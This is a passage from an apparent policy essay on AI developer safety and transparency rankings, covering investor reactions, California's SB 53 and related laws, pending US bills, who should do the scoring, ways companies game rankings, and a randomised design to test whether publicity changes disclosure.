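| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, whose shares trade in New York |
| Meta | Shares trade in New York |
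| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong |
| Z.ai | Shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Published its filing for a US listing in October 2026 and amended it in November |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which planned to list in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reported in October 2025 to be preparing for a possible listing; Microsoft, a listed company, took a stake of about 27% that month |
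| Mistral | Private; the listed chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Private; grew out of a Chinese hedge fund |

Investors can react to a listed company's safety grade, but they don't always have much reason to. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so shareholders can infer little about next year's profits from a bad safety grade for their models. Z.ai depends much more on its models, but its score fell between the editions before and after its listing. Going public did not bring a quick improvement, though a few months is a short time over which to judge changes in such a noisy index.

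No known study has measured how developers' share prices moved after an AI safety ranking, and an effect would be hard to detect. If a share usually moves by about 2% a day for other reasons, a single announcement would have to move it by about 4% to stand out. Averaging over four editions lowers that to 2%, which is still $60 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. Few people would expect a ranking to move the price that much. An effect would be easier to detect at a smaller company that sells little besides AI, and Anthropic's listing would add a much larger company that also sells little else.

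Anthropic already tells investors a good deal about safety in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The list of risks fills 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

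Length is weak evidence of openness, because companies list every risk they can think of partly to avoid being sued by investors over one they left out. The SFI would have given no points for such general warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats making models behave as intended mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

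The more specific statements are more useful because a scorer can compare them with the company's safety framework. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will accept evaluators embedded in the company but will not slow development on its own. It also says that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. In the amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. US law makes a company liable to investors for materially false statements in an S-1, so a contradiction between the S-1 and the safety framework would be worth pursuing.

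However, securities law protects investors, so a company has to disclose a risk to public safety only when it could also affect the value of their investment. This is usually true of a catastrophe but not of every failed safety test.

Anthropic's shareholders will also have limited power to act on what they read. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission. Outside investors could still sell their shares, and the share price matters because Anthropic may need more capital. It has about $131 billion on hand but has committed roughly six times as much to computing power.

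### The ranking that reached lawmakers

The best-documented use of an AI ranking is in public policy. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for serious harm, and commissioned an expert report on regulating frontier AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cited the FMTI. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* concludes that the report's recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers "clearly informed" SB 53, the law that followed in 2025.

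A score thus went into a report that helped to shape a law. But Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the FMTI, was also one of the report's lead writers, so the other writers could have heard his conclusions without a published ranking. The figure they quoted was about the sources of training data, which SB 53 does not cover. The index probably gave evidence to people who already wanted transparency rules, and there is little sign that it persuaded anyone else.

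Other lawmakers have reached similar conclusions without mentioning a ranking. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly states that not all developers have provided consistent and sufficient reporting, and that mandatory, standardised reports are therefore necessary. An index that scores every developer on the same items is well suited to proving the first claim. There is no public evidence that a regulator has opened an investigation because of an index.

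### What developers now have to publish

A ranking may matter more by indirectly influencing the law than by embarrassing developers, because a legal duty applies whether or not customers or investors are paying attention. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as the first enforceable US regulatory framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

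New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted rules on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties, and developers can sign a Code of Practice as one way to show they comply.

| Rules | In force | What developers must publish | What authorities receive privately |
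|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | A summary of the content used in training | Technical documentation on request |
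| EU Code of Practice (safety chapter) | Same dates, for companies that sign | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model reports |

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

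Much disclosure remains voluntary. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public how much computing power or energy it used, how many people use its models, or what its system prompts contain. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise its risk assessments but not to publish the full results or methods. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is also optional. SB 53 does not cover developers that train with less computing power than its threshold, however dangerous their models may be.

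These laws make AI rankings more comparable to Taiwan's than they were when the first ones appeared. Most IDTRS items were already legal duties, so the SFI was partly checking compliance. A ranking of AI developers can now do something similar. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That amount is trivial for a company that has raised more than $100 billion, but a public lawsuit would attract more attention than a failing grade from a charity.

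SB 53 also makes it harder to tell whether a ranking works. If every large developer publishes a framework in 2026, the main reason will be that the law requires it. A ranking's effect will be visible only in the items that developers disclose voluntarily.

SB 53 does not specify how strict a framework must be. A company can legally replace a firm promise to pause development with a vague one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Somebody still has to compare the two versions and tell the public which is weaker. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the way California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. If that consensus holds, publishing a framework will soon no longer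 distinguish one developer from another, so only the contents will be worth scoring.

### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government had no equivalent of SB 53 at the start of December 2026. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an agreement that covers independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes the agreement as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

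The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

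None of these commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, so a company could meet every deadline while outsiders learn only that it hired an auditor. A ranking could make the pledge more useful by recording who the auditor is, what it may examine and whether the public will see its conclusions. The index's four other companies, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not sign the accord, so scorers have no commitments under it to check for them.

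Congress was considering three bills that would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a shared structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who would do the testing:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
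|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Requires a licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, basing it on the core of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size. It would also have replaced state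 rules with national ones. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

Small changes in such texts affect how much a developer has to report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the earlier draft, unlike the state laws, did not require a catastrophe's deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) added that condition. Under it, a model that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate accidents would not meet the definition.

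Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, who published a first outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Three more editions of the AI Safety Index would appear in that time. Any of the bills would still need the signature of President Trump, who opposes robust regulation.

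All three bills would give testers more information than is now available to any ranking. Whether customers, investors and outside scorers could use it would depend on how much of it the testers had to publish.

### A regulator, an industry body, a charity or a university

An official scorer can include every company, as Taiwan's exchange did, whereas the private FMTI gave no score to many of the developers that declined to take part. It can also examine confidential material that a private scorer can't, such as the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, having the government assess safety could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. It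 also warns that such a system would depend on the staff and tools of the federal agency responsible.

The small number of developers also makes an official ranking vulnerable to politics. Taiwan's exchange covered so many companies that few of their grades can have mattered to the government. A federal ranking would cover a handful of companies, including military suppliers and one that has been fighting the government in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the government's supply chain risk designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. If the same government gave Anthropic a low grade for disclosure, or a favoured supplier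 a high one, readers could not tell whether the company had earned it.

Developers have proposed a third kind of organisation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that took as its model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, but they can't simply leave when it disciplines them, because the law requires most brokers to belong and a federal regulator supervises it. Without similar legal backing, an AI body would be grading the companies that fund it, and those companies could leave.

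Developers can ignore the charities and universities that rank them, as xAI did when it stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, and these organizations can have their own interests in the result. But no government can order them to change a grade. Anyone who distrusts one of them can also start a rival ranking from the same public documents, which would be impossible if the scores were based on confidential files.

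Ideally, a regulator would require all developers to publish the same facts in the same format, and at least two independent groups would score them. Taiwan partly separated these roles by having the SFI do the scoring, although the SFI still worked for the exchange. California's mandatory frameworks and model reports are the beginnings of such a system. Its incident reports don't help yet because the state keeps them confidential, and from 2027 it will publish only anonymised totals, which don't show which company had the incidents.

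## How to publish a ranking and test whether it works

An AI ranking's organisers should publish every developer's position. Taiwan's exchange named only the top third of companies at first and graded all of them later. Naming only the best gives companies less reason to fight the ranking and gives the winners something to advertise. In Taiwan it also made the unnamed companies hard to identify, because there were several hundred of them. With nine AI developers, anyone who saw the top three could list the other six, but they couldn't tell whether a developer came fourth or ninth, so a company at the bottom would gain nothing from moving up a few places.

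### Ranks, tiers or individual marks

Ranks make easy headlines, but they can turn a tiny difference in score into a whole place. The marking of the 2025 FMTI gives an idea of how large a difference needs to be. The two people who marked each company for Wan and colleagues disagreed on an average of 10.6 of its 100 indicators. If each of those marks could equally well have gone either way, the standard error of a company's score would be:

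√(10.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 points

The error in the difference between two companies' scores would be √2 times as large, or about 2.3 points. A gap of less than about 4.5 points could therefore come from the marking alone. By this standard, the index can't separate Amazon (39) from either OpenAI (35) or Google (41). The markers' discussions probably reduced the real error, but any documents they missed would have increased it.

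Tiers hide small gaps between most companies but exaggerate them at the boundaries. OpenAI, for example, dropped from a C+ to a C in the AI Safety Index after losing 0.03 points. The percentage bands that Taiwan now uses hide progress. They also would not work for nine developers, because 5% of nine is less than one company.

Marks for each item are the most useful result for companies, which can see what to fix, and for critics, who can check the marking. But nine companies and 40 items make 360 marks, too many for most readers. The organisers could publish all the marks below a short summary that sorts the companies into a few groups, separated by gaps larger than the likely error in the scores. The summary should make the lowest group as easy to find as the highest.

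The summary should also state what the ranking measures. The cover of the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *112 年度公司治理評鑑系統評鑑結果暨評鑑程序說明* (2024) warns readers not to rely too heavily on the results, which show only how a company performed on the evaluation's own indicators. An AI ranking could include a line next to the grades explaining that a high score means a company disclosed a lot, not that its models are safe.

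### Drafts, deadlines and missing answers

Companies should see their draft scores, because scorers miss information. A long review gives staff time to find documents and get lawyers' approval, but it favours companies that can spare people to argue for points. The FMTI team's exchanges with companies ran through August and September 2025.

A reasonable compromise would be to give all companies the same two weeks to comment in writing. The organisers could then publish two scores for each company. The first would count only what was public on the cut-off date, including documents the scorers had missed. The second would add anything the company disclosed during the review. This would keep the main benefit of contacting companies, which is that questions prompt new disclosures. Readers could also see how much the review added to each company's score.

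Frequent rankings keep up with new models but produce more noise and more work. The FMTI team needed a year for its 2025 edition, and in December it published scores for models that had been the companies' flagships in May. The Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, but its scores can jump between editions for no obvious reason. A full ranking once a year, on a date announced in advance, is probably enough if the organisers also check a short list of items within a month of each major model release. Developers often drop disclosures when they release a new model, and a yearly ranking alone could miss this for months.

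AI agents could make these checks affordable. The agent that Wan and colleagues used was good at finding facts scattered across many web pages, but worse at finding those that required close reading of a few long technical documents. Some of what it retrieved was irrelevant. Later models are more capable, but a person should still confirm that a disclosure is missing before the organisers publish the finding.

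If a ranking leaves out developers that won't answer questions, a company can avoid a bad grade by staying silent, though the scorers may know too little about such a company to grade it fairly. Of the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 FMTI, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, one said it was too busy, and one said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses. The last reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

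The organisers should score every developer from its public documents and note which developers did not reply to them. They should not deduct points for silence, because missing information already lowers a developer's score. With a separate penalty, the score would measure responsiveness to the organisers as well as openness to the public.

### When to raise the bar

If most companies earn most of the points, the ranking no longer separates them or gives the leaders a reason to improve. Taiwan's exchange responded to this problem by adding tiers at the top. The 2025 FMTI changed nearly all of its indicators, which made its scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute was more cautious in July 2026, when it kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents.

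A fixed core of indicators, worded the same way every year, would solve most of this problem. Once, say, 80% of companies had satisfied an item for two years in a row, the organisers could add harder items outside the core. In the first year of a new item, they would score companies on both the old and new lists. If the average on the old list rose from 60 to 68 while the new list started at 45, readers would know that disclosure had improved by 8 points and that the lower figure came from a harder test.

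The organisers should keep checking items that every developer already discloses. All 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI, for example, published their terms of use and a log of changes to their models. Such items don't help to rank the companies, but a developer could stop disclosing them, and the organisers would miss the change if they had dropped the items.

### The case against ranking

Some people who want more transparency think that ranking companies would produce less of it. This objection came up in a discussion of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The G7 group of rich democracies began the process in 2023, and it produced a code of conduct for AI developers. Organisations can voluntarily report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire, which originally had 39 questions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has published these reports since 2025, but it does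 not score the answers or check whether they are true.

On 3 June 2025, researchers presented scoring criteria and a sample ranking of these reports at a meeting in Tokyo. Company staff who had written reports attended, along with officials and academics. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) says that some participants objected strongly. They feared that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and shift attention from transparency to what OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* calls "performance signalling". The OECD paper instead favours treating a report as a sign of effort and giving the company credit for choosing openness. According to the researchers' slides, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), many companies opposed any scoring that ignored differences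 between business models.

They were right about business models. The organisations that have reported include telephone companies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, and ranking a school against OpenAI would make no sense. This is a good argument for ranking only companies that do similar work, such as frontier AI developers.

The other objections are weaker. The companies at the meeting had an interest in not being ranked, and they had already chosen to report, so they could only guess what would deter others. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey with 110 responses, including some from people outside the scheme. It found that the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, were hard to compare. A company with better practices than its rivals therefore gains little reputation from reporting them. This also discourages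 participation. The paper also notes that companies may resist comparisons that would expose their gaps.

Participation figures allow a rough test. The table covers the six companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index that could also have reported under the Hiroshima scheme. It leaves out the three Chinese developers because the scheme's rules on eligible countries appear to exclude them.

| Company | Hiroshima report, 2025 or 2026 (unranked) | Own report for the 2025 FMTI (ranked) | AI Safety Index survey, July 2026 (ranked) |
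|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |
| Total | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

These developers took part in the ranked schemes at least as often as in the unranked one. Meta responded to both rankings but has not filed a Hiroshima report, although it helped shape the framework. The number of companies answering the AI Safety Index survey had also risen from two to five by December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

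The wider figures are more favourable to the objectors. The number of companies writing reports for the FMTI fell from 14 to seven, while Hiroshima reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in the first eleven months of 2026. Of the 25 organisations that wrote Hiroshima reports in 2025, 16 appear to have done so again, compared with seven of the FMTI's 14. But the FMTI asked many more questions and made them harder in 2025, whereas OECD (2026) describes a simpler second version of the Hiroshima scheme, aimed especially at small and medium-sized companies. That version was launched in Paris, and ten of the 19 newcomers were French. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, promised to use it, but fewer than half had reported by late November.

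The comparison is also flawed because the AI Safety Index gives companies credit for filing a Hiroshima report. Some frontier developers may therefore have joined that unranked scheme partly to do better in the ranked index.

Rankings may therefore put off some smaller companies, but there is little sign that they put off frontier developers. Organisers can limit the damage by scoring public documents, so that companies stay on the list even if they refuse to cooperate. The objection is strongest for a scheme that depends entirely on companies' goodwill.

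### How companies game a ranking

The concern about distorted incentives is harder to answer, because a company can raise its score without telling the public much. One way is to write boilerplate that fits an indicator's wording. If an indicator asks whether a developer has a process for managing risks, "we have robust processes for managing risks" might earn the point. Boilerplate is common even without scores. Bogen and colleagues found that many questions in the Hiroshima scheme asked whether an organisation did something, and that the answers rarely explained how. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

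Scorers can detect boilerplate by replacing the company's name in a sentence with a rival's. If the sentence would be just as true, it contains little information. They can also compare the wording with last year's report and with other companies' reports. The remedy is to ask for specific facts, such as the date of the last risk review, what changed as a result, and who could have stopped the release.

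Scores can also reflect the effort a company puts into its submission. AI21 Labs, for example, gained 19 points after seeing its draft marks. Publishing scores from before and after the review would reveal such changes. Readers would also need to see which items changed, because a large difference could come from valuable new disclosure rather than gaming.

A company can instead publish only harmless items, and the 2025 FMTI suggests what this looks like. The table shows how many of its 13 companies listed their models' abilities, risks or safeguards, how many published test results, and how many gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

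| Subject | Published a list | Published test results | Let outsiders repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards built into the model | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published adequate tests of risks. A company can list risks with little effort and without committing to anything. If a ranking gives one point for the list and one for the test results, many companies will publish only the list. The organisers can watch for this by reporting progress separately for easy and demanding items. If the total rises only because companies are publishing more lists, the ranking has had little effect on the disclosures that matter.

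The most worrying sign is a high mark alongside poor conduct. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but says Meta undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company and by suppressing dissent in other ways. A checklist of the policy's contents would not show this. The organisers could print a short record of court findings, regulators' decisions and confirmed incidents beside each score. They should not add it to the score, because a disclosure ranking should not become a general verdict on the company.

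Taiwan's accounting scandals could be used to check how often companies that behaved badly had received good marks. 莊季鈺's 2008 thesis on Ya Hsin, an electronics company, names Infodisc, Procomp, Rebar and Ya Hsin itself as companies at the centre of major scandals. Studies of the IDTRS don't report these companies' grades, so it is still unclear whether the SFI had rated them well.

The old lists would show how the exchange graded Rebar and Ya Hsin before their scandals broke in 2007, a year after it first published a grade for every company. A grade of B for either would prove little, because more than half of all companies got one in the 2006 results. Infodisc and Procomp collapsed in 2004, when the exchange was naming only the top third of companies. A proper check would compare the earlier grades of every company later found to have falsified its accounts with those of honest companies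 of the same size. For now, the nearest evidence is Chang and Fang's finding that companies in the "more transparent" group managed their earnings about as much as the others.

### Randomising indicators instead of companies

These precautions would make a ranking more informative, but they would not show whether publishing it changes anything. The Wisconsin hospital study came close to testing this by comparing hospitals whose reports were made public with hospitals whose reports were kept private. The obvious equivalent for AI is to publish the scores of some randomly chosen developers and give the others their scores privately.

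There are too few frontier developers for this to work well. Nine companies can be split into groups of five and four in only 126 ways:

9! ÷ (5! × 4!) = 126

Suppose each of the five companies with public scores improves by more than any of the four with private scores. If publication had no effect, a random split would produce this result one time in 126, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008. A test that compares the companies' order can't give a lower p-value with this split.

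There are 20 ways to pair a company from the public group with one from the private group, and the public company would have to improve more in at least 18 of them for the result to meet the usual 5% threshold. With 18 pairs, the p-value would be 4/126, or 0.032. With 17, it would be 7/126, or 0.056. The test would probably miss a real but moderate effect, especially as a lawsuit or change of leadership at one company could alter how the companies rank on improvement. The organisers would also have to leave four major developers out of their public ranking, and a journalist could easily score those four from the same documents.

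Randomising the indicators is better. The organisers could choose 40 voluntary items and group them into 20 pairs, so that the two items in each pair are about equally hard to disclose and are already satisfied by about the same number of companies. For example, they could pair the system prompt with the whistleblowing policy, since both are texts that a company already has. A coin toss would then decide which item in each pair to publicise. Each developer would privately receive its marks on all 40 items, but the public would see only the marks and total for the 20 publicised items.

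The result would be:

publicity effect = share of gaps closed on publicised items − share of gaps closed on private items

A gap is an item that a company did not disclose at the start. Because every company has items in both groups, a new chief executive or a generally more open policy should affect both groups about equally. The 20 coin tosses have 2²⁰ possible outcomes, just over a million, so the test no longer requires a near-perfect result.

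The 40 items and nine companies produce 360 marks, but these are not 360 independent results, because there are only 20 coin tosses and a new law or fashion could affect one item at every company. The researchers should therefore calculate one difference for each pair of items and test those 20 differences.

A rough calculation suggests that this is enough to detect a large effect. Suppose six companies have a gap on each item, and within a year they close 30% of the publicised gaps and 15% of the private ones. If companies decide independently and the items in each pair are fairly well matched, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points. The 15-point effect would be statistically significant about three times in four. The test would usually miss an effect half as large, so the organisers should plan to combine several years' results or use more items.

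The organisers would have to promise companies never to publish the private marks. Only the scorers' work would be secret, since anyone could still read the companies' documents. To limit the harm to the public, the trial should leave out any item that people urgently need to know about.

### When one indicator affects another

Publicity about one item can change what a company does about another. A low mark on naming outside testers might lead a developer to rewrite its system card's whole section on testing, which would also fill gaps that had not been publicised. Or a busy team might neglect other items to work on the publicised ones. The table shows how these effects would change the result, using invented figures and assuming that companies would close 10% of gaps without any publicity.

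| What happens | Publicised gaps closed | Private gaps closed | Measured effect | Real gain across all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Companies also improve private items | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 12.5 points |
| Companies neglect private items | 30% | 4% | 26 points | 7 points |

The test would give its most impressive result when publicity did the least good overall. It would also miss any general effect. If a company were so embarrassed by its total score that it improved all 40 items equally, the test would show no effect.

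Putting closely related items in the same group would reduce spillover. For example, the researchers could publicise all the items on outside testing or keep them all private. This would leave fewer independent units, making the test less sensitive. The researchers should compare progress on the private items with the trend before the trial. If companies had been closing 10% of those gaps a year and then closed only 4%, they probably neglected the private items. If they closed 15%, the publicity may have helped with private items as well, or something else may have changed. Scoring developers outside the ranking on the same items, without contacting them, could help to separate these explanations.

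### The baseline, the archive and a rule for credit

All of this requires a record from before the ranking began, which Taiwan never had. Before announcing the items, the organisers should score each developer's documents as they stood at two or three earlier dates. With only one early score, a company that was already improving would look as if it had responded to the ranking.

Rankers also need to save dated copies of every system card, safety framework, policy and web page they use. About a third of the Hiroshima reports relied heavily on links, and Bogen and colleagues warn that companies can change or delete the linked pages. With an archive, new scorers could mark old and new documents together without knowing which items had been publicised, so they couldn't be more generous to the items they expected to improve.

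The organisers should publish the trial's plan before it starts, including the items, the pairs and how they will calculate the result. They should also fix a rule for when to credit a particular disclosure to the ranking. A reasonable rule would require all of the following:

- The archive shows that the company had not disclosed the information before it received its marks or the organisers' questions.
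- The company disclosed it before the next round's cut-off date.
- No law, signed commitment, lawsuit or press investigation called for the same disclosure at about the same time.
- The company disclosed it again for its next major model, if the item concerns a particular model.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy would fail the first condition, because the company appears to have published it before the first AI Safety Index. Anthropic's policy would fail the third condition, because California had just passed a law on whistleblowers. The energy figures that AI21 Labs gave the FMTI in 2024 would fail the last condition, but the organisers could still record them as a temporary gain.

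To apply the third condition consistently, the organisers need a dated list of outside pressures for each item. The Future of Life Institute already has part of such a list, since it gives its experts the relevant provisions of the European code and of laws in California, New York and Illinois as background for grading. The organisers could add court cases and major news stories.

If a disclosure meets every condition, the organisers should attribute it to the ranking process as a whole. They should claim that publicity had an effect only if companies close more gaps on the publicised items than on the private ones.
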